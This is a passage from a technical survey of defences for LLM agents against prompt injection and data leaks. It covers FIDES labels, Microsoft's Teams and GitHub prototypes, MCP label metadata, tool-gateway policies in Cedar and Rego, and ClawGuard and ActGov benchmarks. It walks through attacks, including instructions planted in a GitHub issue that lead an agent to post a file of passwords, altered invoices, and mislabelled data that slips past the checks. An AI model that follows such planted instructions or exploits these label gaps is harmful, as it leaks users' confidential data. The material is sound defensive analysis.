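In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also built FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to it. The comparisons are between an agent that has nobody to approve a blocked call and an unprotected agent that may do anything, but many products ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each design needs. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

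| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval (%) | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Approvals in completed tasks, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Basic, with label checks | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

Label checks look better on this measure. An agent that can ask a person for approval completes as many tasks with the checks as without them, and FIDES completes more. FIDES did not need fewer approvals than the basic planner with checks, but its extension, Prudentia, needed far fewer.

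Prudentia shows the model which policies apply to each tool and the conversation's label. Before inspecting hidden data, the model must explain why it wants to. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing ten tasks. One endorsement lets the agent do all ten, while inspecting the email without endorsement would lead to ten approval requests.

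However, a user who endorses an email also endorses any planted instructions in it, and the agent can then act on them without asking again. The analysis assumes that people would notice an attack and refuse. Prudentia also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 US cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the basic planner with label checks.

None of these tests used a model released in 2026. Kravchenko and colleagues built APPA to reduce the drawbacks of strict labels in another way. It can move a risky read into a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the main conversation keeps its label. In their own tests, on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, APPA completed 64.2 to 91 per cent of tasks, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Because the tasks differ, it is unclear from these figures whether APPA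 does better than FIDES.

### Leaks through the choice of actions

Costa and colleagues show that Algorithm 4 can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two possible states of the company's data, d_1 and d_2, that look the same to an outsider because they differ only in secret data, such as next quarter's price. Write this as d_1 =_L d_2. Let g be the effect that a particular sequence of actions has on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence the agent can carry out, that

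if d_1 =_L d_2, then g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)

If the agent carried out the same actions in both states, the outsider would still see no difference. This rules out copying the price into a message to the outsider, because the message would differ between the two states.

The definition compares the effects of the same actions, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which actions the agent chooses. Suppose an agent compares a customer's offer with a secret minimum price and then accepts or declines. Even if the reply doesn't mention the minimum, the customer learns whether the offer was high enough. After several offers, the customer can estimate the minimum quite closely. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover side channels such as timing.

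A stricter property, non-interference, would also cover the choice of actions. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any call that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. The wholesaler's agent would then be unable to answer a delivery question after opening the price file. They chose the weaker property because it leaves the agent useful, and similar systems for phones and browsers also enforce the weaker property.

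### False content in permitted actions

Planted instructions can also change what an agent writes without breaking either policy. In the second email task, an outsider could make the second model return an empty summary. The main model would send it to the right person, and every check would pass. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks makes the agent recommend a place the attacker chose. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent such changes, but the text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could withhold the text or warn the user.

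False content matters more when it determines what an action does. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the second model may extract the account number from a document that an outsider has altered. The tested policy for transfers ignored the arguments' labels, so it could allow this payment. The full version of the first policy would block it because it requires trusted arguments, but it would also block payments based on genuine invoices from outside. To pay those, the company needs a trusted record of its suppliers' account numbers or a person to check each payment.

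The final answer to the user is another gap, as it was in EchoLeak. In their main design, Costa and colleagues treat answers as inconsequential and check only tool calls, but they note that the software can apply policies to answers too.

### Tools that read and send in one call

Some tools read data and send it in a single call. For example, a tool that forwards an email may need only the email's number and a recipient. Both arguments can be trusted and public even if the email is confidential. Algorithm 4 checks the labels of the arguments before the call, but it doesn't add the labels of the data the tool reads until after the email has been sent.

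Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate this problem with a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. In their solution, each tool declares in advance what kind of data it will read. The policy engine then checks the label the conversation would have after the call, and blocks the call if the recipient may not read the data. A company using FIDES could write a special policy for such tools or split them into separate reading and sending steps.

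### Missing and wrong labels

The policies can only be as accurate as the labels. Costa and colleagues build the list of an email's readers from its addresses, but acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. The list is then too short, and the agent may refuse to send someone information they already have. A list that is too long is more dangerous because it permits a leak.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden description. The policies allowed this because the test's integrity labels marked amounts as trusted. But a stranger who sends a payment chooses its amount, so in a real bank account an outsider might be able to trigger the same password change.

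A company can let a classifier scan documents for planted instructions and mark the clean ones as trusted. The agent could then do more, but any attack the classifier missed would count as trusted data. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees.

Labels also have to last as long as the data. If an agent saves a note in one session and reads it in another, a system that tracks labels only within a session has no record of where the note came from. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that the label survives only if the software stores it with the note and restores it when the agent reads the note again.

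## Sending messages: rules for a Teams channel, an inbox and a GitHub issue

In May and June 2026, Microsoft described prototypes that apply FIDES labels to real mail, Teams and GitHub tools. Their rules are only a few lines long, so a reader can work out exactly which messages they block and which they allow.

### An inbox with mixed readers

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a leak that can happen without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent working alone might include Priya's numbers in its reply to Marco.

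Priya's email has the reader set {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the reader set

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent may not send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be different:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent could then answer Marco without asking, because both emails had already gone to him.

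The same calculation also delays harmless replies. The agent cannot thank Priya for the preview without asking, because she never received Marco's email. It would have to ask even if Priya had copied Marco on her email, since the reader set would then be {Alex, Marco}, which does not include her. The agent can answer Marco without asking if it does so before opening Priya's email, because the reader set is still {Alex, Marco}. Handling each email in a separate conversation would avoid many of these questions, but not when a reply needs information from both emails.

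### The Teams rule step by step

For Teams, Microsoft wrote the check in Rego, the policy language of the open-source project Open Policy Agent. The rule applies to `SendMessageToChannel`, a tool that posts a message in a Teams channel. The policy engine receives the tool call with its labels and does the following:

1. It reads the integrity label of the whole call, which reflects everything in the agent's context.
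2. It reads the confidentiality label of the message text, which is a list of the users who may read it.
3. It calls `ListChannelMembers`, a read-only tool on the same server, to get the channel's current members.
4. It subtracts the permitted readers from the members. Anyone left over would gain access to the text.
5. If the context is trusted, it allows the call.
6. If the context is untrusted but nobody is left over, it also allows the call.
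7. If somebody is left over, it asks a person and lists the IDs of the users who would gain access.
8. If none of these conditions applies, it denies the call.

Steps 4 and 6 carry out the reader check from FIDES, R ⊆ S, because R is a subset of S exactly when subtracting S from R leaves nothing. The condition in step 7 holds whenever the subtraction produces a result, so the rule should reach step 8 only after an error, such as a failed member lookup.

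Microsoft's sample call posts a short notice about a coming product launch. The context is untrusted, and only two people are allowed to read the text. The message is sent if the channel contains only those two, but the agent has to ask for approval if there is a third member. The sample's approval request identifies that member by user ID, so a finished product would have to show a name for the reviewer to make a sensible decision.

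The engine looks up the channel's members just before sending, so the list is current. But the rule does not account for people who join later and may be able to scroll back to the message.

### Why a trusted context is enough

Step 5 applies robust declassification, Costa and colleagues' assumption that a release is intentional if nothing untrusted influenced it. Alex can therefore ask the agent to announce a confidential decision to a new group without confirming the announcement.

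However, the model's own mistakes also pass this check. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post draft prices in the pricing team's channel, and the model picks a company-wide channel with a similar name. Alex's request and the price file are both trusted, so step 5 allows the message even if step 4 has identified hundreds of people who should not see the prices.

This could also defeat the check in the inbox example. Microsoft specifies the confidentiality labels of the two emails but not their integrity labels. If a company marks mail between colleagues as trusted and applies the Teams rule to its mail tool, the agent can send Priya's figures to Marco. To stop this leak, the company needs either a mail rule without step 5 or labels that mark colleagues' mail as untrusted.

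Without step 5, the agent would have to ask whenever anybody gained access. A reviewer who read the request carefully would notice a wrong channel, but people read less carefully as requests pile up. A company could instead keep step 5 for small internal channels and remove it for channels with many members or outside guests. The rule already looks up the member list, so this would need little extra information.

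### An agent that sorts GitHub issues

In its announcement of 20 May, Microsoft uses an agent that sorts issues on GitHub, where developers store code in repositories and discuss bugs in issues. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so an outsider can easily put text in front of the agent. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Purpose | Setting in the sample program |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Read an issue | May run in an untrusted context |
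| `read_file` | Read a file from the repository | No restriction; labels the result as private |
| `write_file` | Change a file | Refuses an untrusted context |
| `post_comment` | Comment on a public issue | Refuses a context that is more confidential than public |

An attack on this agent would proceed as follows:

1. The agent reads an issue that contains planted instructions. The result has the label (untrusted, public), and so does the context from then on.
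2. The model follows the instructions and calls `read_file` on a file of passwords and keys. The framework allows the call and labels the result (trusted, private). The context is now (untrusted, private).
3. The model calls `post_comment` with the passwords as text. The tool accepts only public data and the context is private, so the framework stops the call.

With the sample's settings, the framework then prompts a person instead of refusing. If the instructions had told the model to change a file, the framework would have blocked `write_file` once the agent had read the issue.

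This design lets the passwords into the prompt and relies on blocking them on the way out, so every tool that can send data needs a suitable limit. If a developer later added a tool that fetches web addresses and forgot to limit it, the passwords might leak out that way.

Label creep affects this agent too. After reading one private file, it cannot post even a thank-you on the issue without approval. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious and is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire when the software shortens the conversation.

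Agent Framework's confidentiality labels have three levels: public, private and `user_identity`, which covers personal data and credentials. These levels are too coarse for the inbox example. Priya's and Marco's emails would both be private, so a mail tool that accepts private data could send the sales figures to Marco. To prevent this, the inbox rule must check who may read each email, as the Teams rule does.

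The sample also turns off a default setting that hides untrusted results in variables. The developer has to supply the second model that reads the hidden results. Without that model, the tool meant to query it returns only placeholder text, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework.

### Whether an untrusted issue blocks a comment

In the attack above, the framework stops the comment because the agent has read a private file. Planted instructions could also make the agent post a harmful comment with no private data in it, such as a link to a malicious download, under the account of whoever runs the agent. The sources disagree on whether the framework stops such comments by default.

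Microsoft claims in its announcement that FIDES blocks calls to `post_comment` while the context contains any untrusted content. But in the sample program, `post_comment` has only a confidentiality limit. Only `write_file` has `accepts_untrusted=False`, the setting that blocks calls when the context is untrusted.

Microsoft's documentation repeats the sample program but does not make clear whether `post_comment` can run in an untrusted context. It describes `allow_untrusted_tools` as the set of tools that may run in such a context, which suggests that no others may. In the sample, this set contains only `read_issue`, so the framework should refuse both `post_comment` and `read_file`. Yet in the documentation's own walkthrough, `read_file` runs after the agent has read the untrusted issue. If the walkthrough is right, `post_comment` can probably run too, as long as the context is public. `accepts_untrusted=False`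 would also have little purpose if the framework refused tools in untrusted contexts by default.

A developer who wants the stricter behaviour should therefore set `accepts_untrusted=False` on `post_comment` and test it with a harmless issue. The agent will then need approval for every comment it writes after reading an issue, and writing such comments is a large part of its job. The documentation recommends a trial run with enforcement turned off, using the audit log to see which calls the rules would have blocked.

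### Labels and policies in the Model Context Protocol

The agent's software can apply these rules only if it receives labels from the tools. Microsoft's prototypes carry labels in `_meta`, a metadata field in Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages. A tool call carries the label of the context and can carry separate labels for its arguments. The result carries labels for the data it contains.

Each label has a path that identifies the part of the call it applies to. The path `$` stands for the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` for the text of a Teams message. A part without its own label inherits the label of the part that contains it. In the sample Teams call, the context is untrusted but the message text is trusted. This can happen when the text comes from a trusted source that the software labelled separately.

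When the agent's software asks a server for its list of tools, the server can use the same field to attach a policy to each tool, either as a rule written in Rego or as the name of a well-known policy. The Teams rule needs two additions to Rego, one that looks up labels and one that calls read-only tools such as `ListChannelMembers`.

Software that does not recognise the labels can ignore them, so a server can easily start sending them, but they do not protect a company until its agent's software enforces them. Like FIDES, the arrangement relies on honest servers. A malicious server could mark its own text as trusted or attach a policy that allows everything.

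### Labels for tools that supply none

Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels for servers that do not supply them. For each tool, a developer describes the structure of the results, writes a Python function that computes the results' labels from the arguments' labels, and writes a policy or picks a built-in one. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in Work IQ, its set of MCP servers for services such as mail and Teams.

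A company can save some of this work by using MCP's tool annotations, in which a server describes how a tool behaves. One annotation indicates whether a tool only reads data. Another indicates whether it deals with an open world, such as the web, or a closed one, such as a single company's channel lists. Microsoft suggests rules like these:

| Kind of tool | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Read-only, closed world | Always allow |
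| Read-only, open world | Allow only if all arguments are public |
| Destructive | Possibly always ask a person |

The second rule covers tools such as web search. Even though the tool only reads, a search query can reveal a confidential price to the search company, much as an image address carried data out in EchoLeak. None of the three rules clearly covers a tool that adds something without destroying anything, such as one that posts a message, so a company would still need a specific policy for it, like the Teams rule.

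The gateway can also infer labels without a custom function for each tool. Microsoft proposes assuming that all of a tool's arguments may end up in its result. It also proposes marking results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a sign-in as private. These labels are cautious, but the policy engine cannot determine from "private" alone which colleagues may read a result.

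### Private repositories as trusted sources

GitHub's MCP server can supply labels. Microsoft summarises them as "public" and "untrusted" for files and issues from public repositories, and "private" and "trusted" for those from private repositories. However, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the reference page for the package that defines the labels, lists issues as untrusted even in private repositories, where only files count as trusted.

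In *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool*, gokhanarkan (2026) justifies the trusted label on the grounds that only collaborators can add changes to a private repository. But collaborators often add text they did not write, such as a customer's error log or code from an outside library. An attacker could also take over a collaborator's account. Any instructions planted in a file in these ways would still be labelled trusted.

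A wrong integrity label is especially serious under the Teams rule because it would also disable the reader check. The context would stay trusted after the agent had read the file, so step 5 would allow a message to any channel, whoever its members were. The limit on `post_comment` ignores integrity, so it would still keep text from the private repository out of a public issue.

GitHub can also filter content before the agent reads it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how a developer lists the repositories an agent may access and sets a minimum integrity level. At the "approved" level, the agent sees only approved content from those repositories. This is more precise than trusting everything in a private repository, but an agent that sorts public bug reports would miss genuine reports that fall below the chosen level.

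### Combining labels from several repositories

A search can return issues from both public and private repositories, and the software has to give the whole result one label. The first version described in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) labelled the result public if any of the repositories was public. An agent could then have publicly posted text from a private issue because the same search had also returned a public one. The tests did not catch the error because they checked for the same wrong label. A reviewer noticed it, and in the version GitHub adopted on 13 May, a single private repository makes the whole result private.

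An early draft of the rule for repository searches made a similar mistake. It labelled all results public because the person searching could already see them. The label should instead depend on who will read what the agent writes with those results in its context. The published package uses the corrected rule for both kinds of search.

The developers also changed how the labels identify readers. At first, the server tried to list every collaborator on a private repository, and a search covering 30 private repositories could need 60 extra requests to GitHub. In version 1.0.5 of the package, the server sends only the word "private", and the agent's software is supposed to look up the readers before sending something. This avoids those extra requests during searches and gives the policy engine a current list. But if the software skips the lookup, the only information available is that the data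 is private, as in Agent Framework's three-level scheme.

### Missing labels

A label can also be missing. If GitHub's server cannot find out whether a repository is private, it returns the file without a label. gokhanarkan explains that the labels are not yet used as a security barrier, so a failed lookup should not stop the user's work. Once a policy engine relies on the labels, how it treats unlabelled data will determine whether a missing label causes a leak.

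Microsoft warned in its May announcement that Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which is the most permissive combination. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, instructions planted on a page count as trusted. If an unlabelled tool reads a customer database, the agent is allowed to post the database's contents anywhere. Microsoft asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

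In June, Microsoft's documentation said that unlabelled tool output is treated as untrusted and public by default. It described this as secure by default, but only the integrity label, untrusted, is secure. Unlabelled contents of the customer database would count as public, so the limit on `post_comment` would not stop the agent from publishing them.

The documentation is also inconsistent about when this default applies. According to other passages, unlabelled content counts as trusted and public, and the result of a tool without label settings takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. Under the second rule, a web page fetched at a trusted user's request could count as trusted. Developers can avoid relying on these rules by labelling every source explicitly. They can also set `default_confidentiality` to private, although the agent will then need approval for more of its public posts.

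### What Microsoft and GitHub have released

As of June 2026, all of the working parts were experimental or optional:

| Component | Availability | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Experimental, in version 1.3.0 and later | Python only; a .NET version is planned |
| FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Experimental, off unless the user sets `FIDES_IFC=true` | Covers selected GitHub tools and no other MCP servers |
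| Labels from GitHub's MCP server | Optional, on request from the agent's software | The server supplies labels but does not enforce rules |
| Labelling gateway | Open source, for experiments | Covers selected Work IQ tools; others need configuration |

Microsoft plans to propose the labels and policies as an addition to MCP, so they are not yet part of the standard. GitHub's code has changed since May. According to pkg.go.dev, the label package in version 1.0.5 is missing from the latest version of its module, but the site doesn't show whether GitHub moved, renamed or dropped it. A company that builds on these labels should check which ones its version of the server sends.

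## Changing sharing settings: rules at a tool gateway

When an agent changes who can open a document, the gateway receives only a short tool call such as `share_file(file, recipient, role)` and no other text to inspect. Whether this call causes a leak depends on who can open the file before and after the change.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy let a company write rules for such calls. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced AGT as open-source software in April. It was still a public preview that month, so details may have changed. Microsoft presents AGT as filling a gap in MCP, which does not itself check whether an agent may make a particular call. In an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded when written instructions to the model were the only protection.

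### One call through the gateway

Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks her agent to let Nina, a colleague in sales, read next quarter's price file. The model responds with `share_file("prices.xlsx", "nina", "viewer")`, and the gateway handles the call in six steps:

1. It establishes who is calling. AGT identifies the agent by a cryptographic key and gives it a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls when the agent violates a policy. AgentCore can read the user's identity from a signed token.
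2. It identifies the tool, `share_file`. AGT has already scanned the tool's description for hidden instructions. AgentCore leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny.
3. It reads the arguments, here the file, the recipient and the role.
4. It evaluates the rules that apply to this combination of caller, tool and arguments.
5. It acts on the decision. AGT can allow the call, deny it or require a person's approval. AgentCore Policy only allows or denies.
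6. It records the call. AGT's log contains the attempt, the decision and the outcome. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain.

Some of these inputs are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model cannot alter facts in the user's token but does write the tool's arguments. A rule should therefore never treat an argument as proof that the caller has permission. If `share_file` had a fourth argument called `approved`, a manipulated model could set it to true.

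Neither product checks a script that contacts the document store directly. AWS limits its claim to tool traffic routed through AgentCore Gateway, and AGT intercepts calls in the software around the agent rather than in the operating system.

Checking the rules takes very little time, according to Microsoft's own measurements. Its *Governance Overhead Benchmark* gives a median of 0.0086 milliseconds for the policy check alone and 0.069 milliseconds with trust checks and logging included. The slowest 1 per cent of calls took at least 0.032 and 0.416 milliseconds respectively, so the launch announcement's figure of less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls fits the policy check but not the whole process. These measurements do not appear to include finding out who can open a file, which requires a request to the document store and would probably take much longer than the check itself.

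### Cedar, Rego and conflicting rules

AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for writing access rules. AGT accepts Cedar, Rego and simple rules in YAML, a text format for settings. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, recommends YAML for plain allow and deny rules, Rego for complex logic and Cedar when a company wants formal verification.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides a Cedar rule into an effect, a scope and a condition. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope specifies the caller, the action and the resource, and the condition adds further tests, such as a limit on an amount. AWS describes how Cedar combines the rules:

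- If no rule matches, Cedar denies the call.
- If any `forbid` rule matches, Cedar denies the call, even if a `permit` rule also matches.
- If at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, Cedar allows the call.

The order of the rules does not matter. An administrator can forbid all sharing from the legal department's folder without searching for every older rule that permits it. However, a `forbid` rule can cancel more than its author intended. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, the two rules block every refund for gold customers.

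Rego doesn't impose these conventions, so the author has to write the default answer and the order of precedence into the rules. But a Rego rule can return more than yes or no. Microsoft's Teams rule, for example, lists the people who would gain access. Cedar excludes loops and stored state, which makes its rules easier for software to analyse.

Cedar rules also cannot open files or use the network (*Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide hosted by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong). A rule therefore can't look up who has access to the price file. Other software has to look that up and give the rule the result.

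### Calculating who gains access

The following example is constructed and does not come from either company's documentation. Let R_before be the people who can open a file before a call, and R_after those who could open it after the call. The new readers are

N = R_after \ R_before

where the backslash means "without". Let S be the people who may read the file without further approval, and P the outside partners who may read it if an employee confirms. The policy engine allows the call if N ⊆ S, asks a person if N is not within S but N ⊆ S ∪ P, and otherwise denies it.

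At the start, the employee and her manager can open the price file, so R_before = {employee, manager}. The company also allows Nina to read it, so S = {employee, manager, Nina}. It has approved Otto, a buyer at a partner company, subject to confirmation, so P = {Otto}. The agent requests the viewer role in each case.

| Recipient | New readers, N | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nina, a colleague | {Nina} | Allow |
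| Otto, an approved partner | {Otto} | Ask the employee |
| An unknown outside address | {the holder of that address} | Deny |
| Anyone with the link | Everyone except the employee and her manager | Deny |

A simpler rule might allow any recipient with a company address. It would allow Nina, but also every warehouse worker and temporary employee. A link that anyone can open would give the rule no address to check. If the recipient is a group, the software has to list its members, including those of any groups inside it, before calculating N.

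The gateway needs to check the role being granted separately. If the agent makes the manager an editor of a file he can already view, N is empty, but in many document stores he could then share the file with others. The company might let agents grant the viewer role and require approval for any role with more permissions.

The part of this rule that allows calls could look like this in Cedar:

```
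permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FileTool__share_file",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.role == "viewer" &&
  context.permittedReaders.containsAll(context.newReaders)
};
```

The model supplies the role, but trusted software must supply `permittedReaders` and `newReaders`, because a manipulated model could leave `newReaders` empty. For a public link, this software can put "anyone" in `newReaders`. No permitted list contains that word, so the rule doesn't match and Cedar denies the call by default. Cedar would also deny the request for Otto, so a company using AgentCore would need a separate approval step for partners.

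AgentCore could do the lookup with interceptors, which HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes as pieces of a company's own code that run before or after a tool call. An interceptor could fetch the current readers and, if the gateway evaluates the policy afterwards, add them to the request. It could also reject the call directly. For AGT, Microsoft has added the Agent Control Specification, which defines what structured information a policy engine receives and when.

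### Moving files and adding people to groups

An agent can give someone access to a file without calling `share_file`. If it moves the price file into a folder that a contractor can open, the contractor will usually be able to open the file too. If the file keeps its existing readers and gains those of the folder, then

R_after = R_before ∪ R_folder

and the contractor is in N, exactly as if the agent had shared the file with him directly. The policy engine should therefore apply the same test to `move_file`.

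Adding a person to a group can open many files at once. Let p be the new member. The engine can allow the addition without asking only if, for every file f that the group can open,

p ∈ R_before(f) ∪ S(f)

In other words, p must already be able to open each file or be permitted to read it. For a group with access to thousands of files, a company could require approval for every new member or keep one list of suitable members for the whole group.

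Calculating from current access also stops some leaks that take two calls. Suppose the agent moves the price file into a private folder, which gives nobody new access, and then shares that folder with Otto. If, before the second call, the engine calculates who would gain access to each file in the folder, it finds that Otto would be able to read the prices. A rule that checks only the folder's name would not detect this.

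AGT does not yet link separate calls. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that a series of individually allowed actions can add up to a malicious one. For example, the agent could read the price file, copy the prices into a new document and share that document with Otto. The new document would have no restricted reader list unless something carried the restriction over from the original, as the labels in FIDES do.

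Microsoft also states on the limitations page that AGT doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Elsewhere, Microsoft claims that AGT catches planted instructions by inspecting tool results, but a company's sharing rules should not depend on that inspection.

### Testing a rule without enforcing it

A new sharing rule may block work that its writer didn't foresee. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to try out a rule on real calls before enforcing it. AgentCore evaluates the trial rule alongside the active ones and records the result, but only the active rules determine whether a call is allowed.

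The most useful measurement is `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, the number of requests the trial rule would have decided differently. If the wholesaler tests a ban on sharing price files outside the company and it would have changed 40 decisions in a month, the administrator can check the records for legitimate partners. If the number stays at zero, AWS says that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. But the rule may still block rare tasks, such as sharing files with the auditors once a year, and a count of zero is not evidence that the rule can stop a leak.

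AgentCore tests each trial rule against the active rules but not against other trial rules. Suppose an administrator is testing a new `permit` for partners and a `forbid` that excludes price files from it. The `forbid` may show no changed decisions, because the active rules already deny those calls and it would make a difference only once the `permit` was active. The administrator would have to activate the `forbid` first or test both rules together outside production.

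A company can also put the whole policy engine into `LOG_ONLY` mode. AgentCore then enforces none of the engine's rules, even those marked as active. This is useful before the first deployment, but if somebody forgets to change the setting, actions that the rules deny will be logged but still go ahead.

### Rules drafted by a model

Writing exact rules for hundreds of tools is a lot of work. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary language. A model translates the description into Cedar, and software then checks that the tools and arguments exist and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. For example, a draft that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum can never match, probably because the model wrote "and" instead of "or".

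Such checks can still miss a rule that differs from what the administrator wanted. In one example in AWS's documentation, the stated requirement is to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the sample rule only allows amounts below $500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Overly broad rules can arise in the same way. If an administrator asks for a rule that lets agents share files "with partners", a model might write one that allows sharing with every outside company in the address book. AWS's analysis can compare two versions of a rule set and report which actions the new version allows in more cases, but the administrator still has to decide whether the change is right. In one of its examples, an added condition makes a rule look stricter but permits more discounts, because it narrows an exception that blocks them.

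### Permissions derived from the user's request

Even a correct company-wide rule permits more than most tasks need. If the employee asks for a summary of her mail, the agent has no reason to share the price file with Nina, although the company would allow it. ClawGuard and ActGov, two research systems, try to limit an agent to what the current request requires.

ClawGuard writes new rules for each session. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, describe the procedure:

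1. Before the agent calls any tool, the model receives the user's request and the standing instructions. It drafts lists of tools, commands, file paths and network destinations that the task needs or must avoid.
2. The user reviews the draft and can change it.
3. The software adds fixed base rules set by the company, such as a ban on reading stored passwords. Neither the model nor the user can override them.
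4. The software then compares every tool call with the lists. It denies anything on a forbidden list, allows a call if everything in it is on a permitted list, and asks the user about the rest. If the lists conflict, the forbidden list wins.

The agent has not called a tool yet, so no outsider's text can influence the draft through a tool result. But the model has to guess what the task will require. If the user asks it to share a report with everyone named in the meeting notes, it can't list the recipients until it has read the notes.

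The draft rules can easily be too broad. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the user wants a summary saved as one particular file, but the rules permit access to the whole reports folder. ClawGuard's format would suit `share_file` poorly because it lists tools, paths and destinations but has no separate entry for recipients. Permission to share a file with Nina might therefore also allow sharing it with Otto.

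*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) develops most of its rules before deployment. A model drafts them from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. Rules based on attack records may only remove or restrict permissions. Administrators review the drafts, and the rules then stay fixed. Some rules derive the tools and resources permitted for each task from the user's original request. Others apply to all tasks, such as a ban on outbound actions whose target came from planted content. A third kind sets conditions for uncertain cases.

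A program called Z3 checks the draft rules for gaps. Let r be a possible description of a call, v a decision, P the rules and A a safety requirement. Z3 searches for a case in which

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

This would be a valid description for which the rules' decision violates the requirement. If Z3 finds one, the model has to revise the rules. If none exists, the rules satisfy the requirement for every valid description.

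The proof doesn't cover errors in the descriptions. At runtime, a model sorts some facts into fixed categories, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user or from untrusted content. If the model wrongly attributes an outsider's address to the user, ActGov may allow the call even though the rules are logically sound. ActGov also focuses on where the recipient came from, and no fact in its published catalogue compares who can read a file before and after a change.

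### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to find the right recipient or target in outside data. AgentDojo supplied 629 attack cases and AgentDyn 560. They used half of each set to develop the rules, which GPT-5.5 drafted and human reviewers checked, and tested on the other half.

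On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 3.6 to 11.1 per cent of runs without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7 per cent with ActGov. On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the rate from 3.1 to 6.9 per cent to zero. When there was no attack, ActGov lowered the agents' task completion rate by up to 16.7 percentage points on AgentDyn and by 4.1 to 14.3 points on AgentDojo.

The rules worked much less well on tasks from the other benchmark, as these results for DeepSeek-v4-pro show:

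| Rules | AgentDyn: tasks completed (%) | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded (%) | AgentDojo: tasks completed (%) | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 8.6 | 87.8 | 6.1 |
| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0 | 0.7 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.0 |

When ActGov used rules from the other benchmark, it stopped every attack, but mainly by refusing most of the work. Many of its rules apply only to certain tasks, such as one that forbids reading a bank balance after a payment unless the task requires it. Only 8 of the 19 published rules apply to both benchmarks. The better AgentDyn results may also somewhat overstate how well ActGov works. The percentages fit a test on all 60 tasks, so the rules were probably developed on the same tasks, with different attacks.

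The human reviewers and the stronger drafting model seem to have helped. When DeepSeek-v4-pro drafted the rules from half the development data, without human review and in half as many rounds, the agent completed 53.3 per cent of AgentDyn tasks. When two other models drafted the rules, it completed about 30 per cent. All three sets of rules kept successful attacks at or below 0.7 per cent, so the sets with lower completion rates were too strict rather than too permissive.

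ActGov did not beat every alternative. Progent, an older system that also restricts tool calls by rules, completed 81.6 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro and let 0.8 per cent of attacks succeed. On AgentDyn with the same model, Progent completed only 21.7 per cent of tasks.

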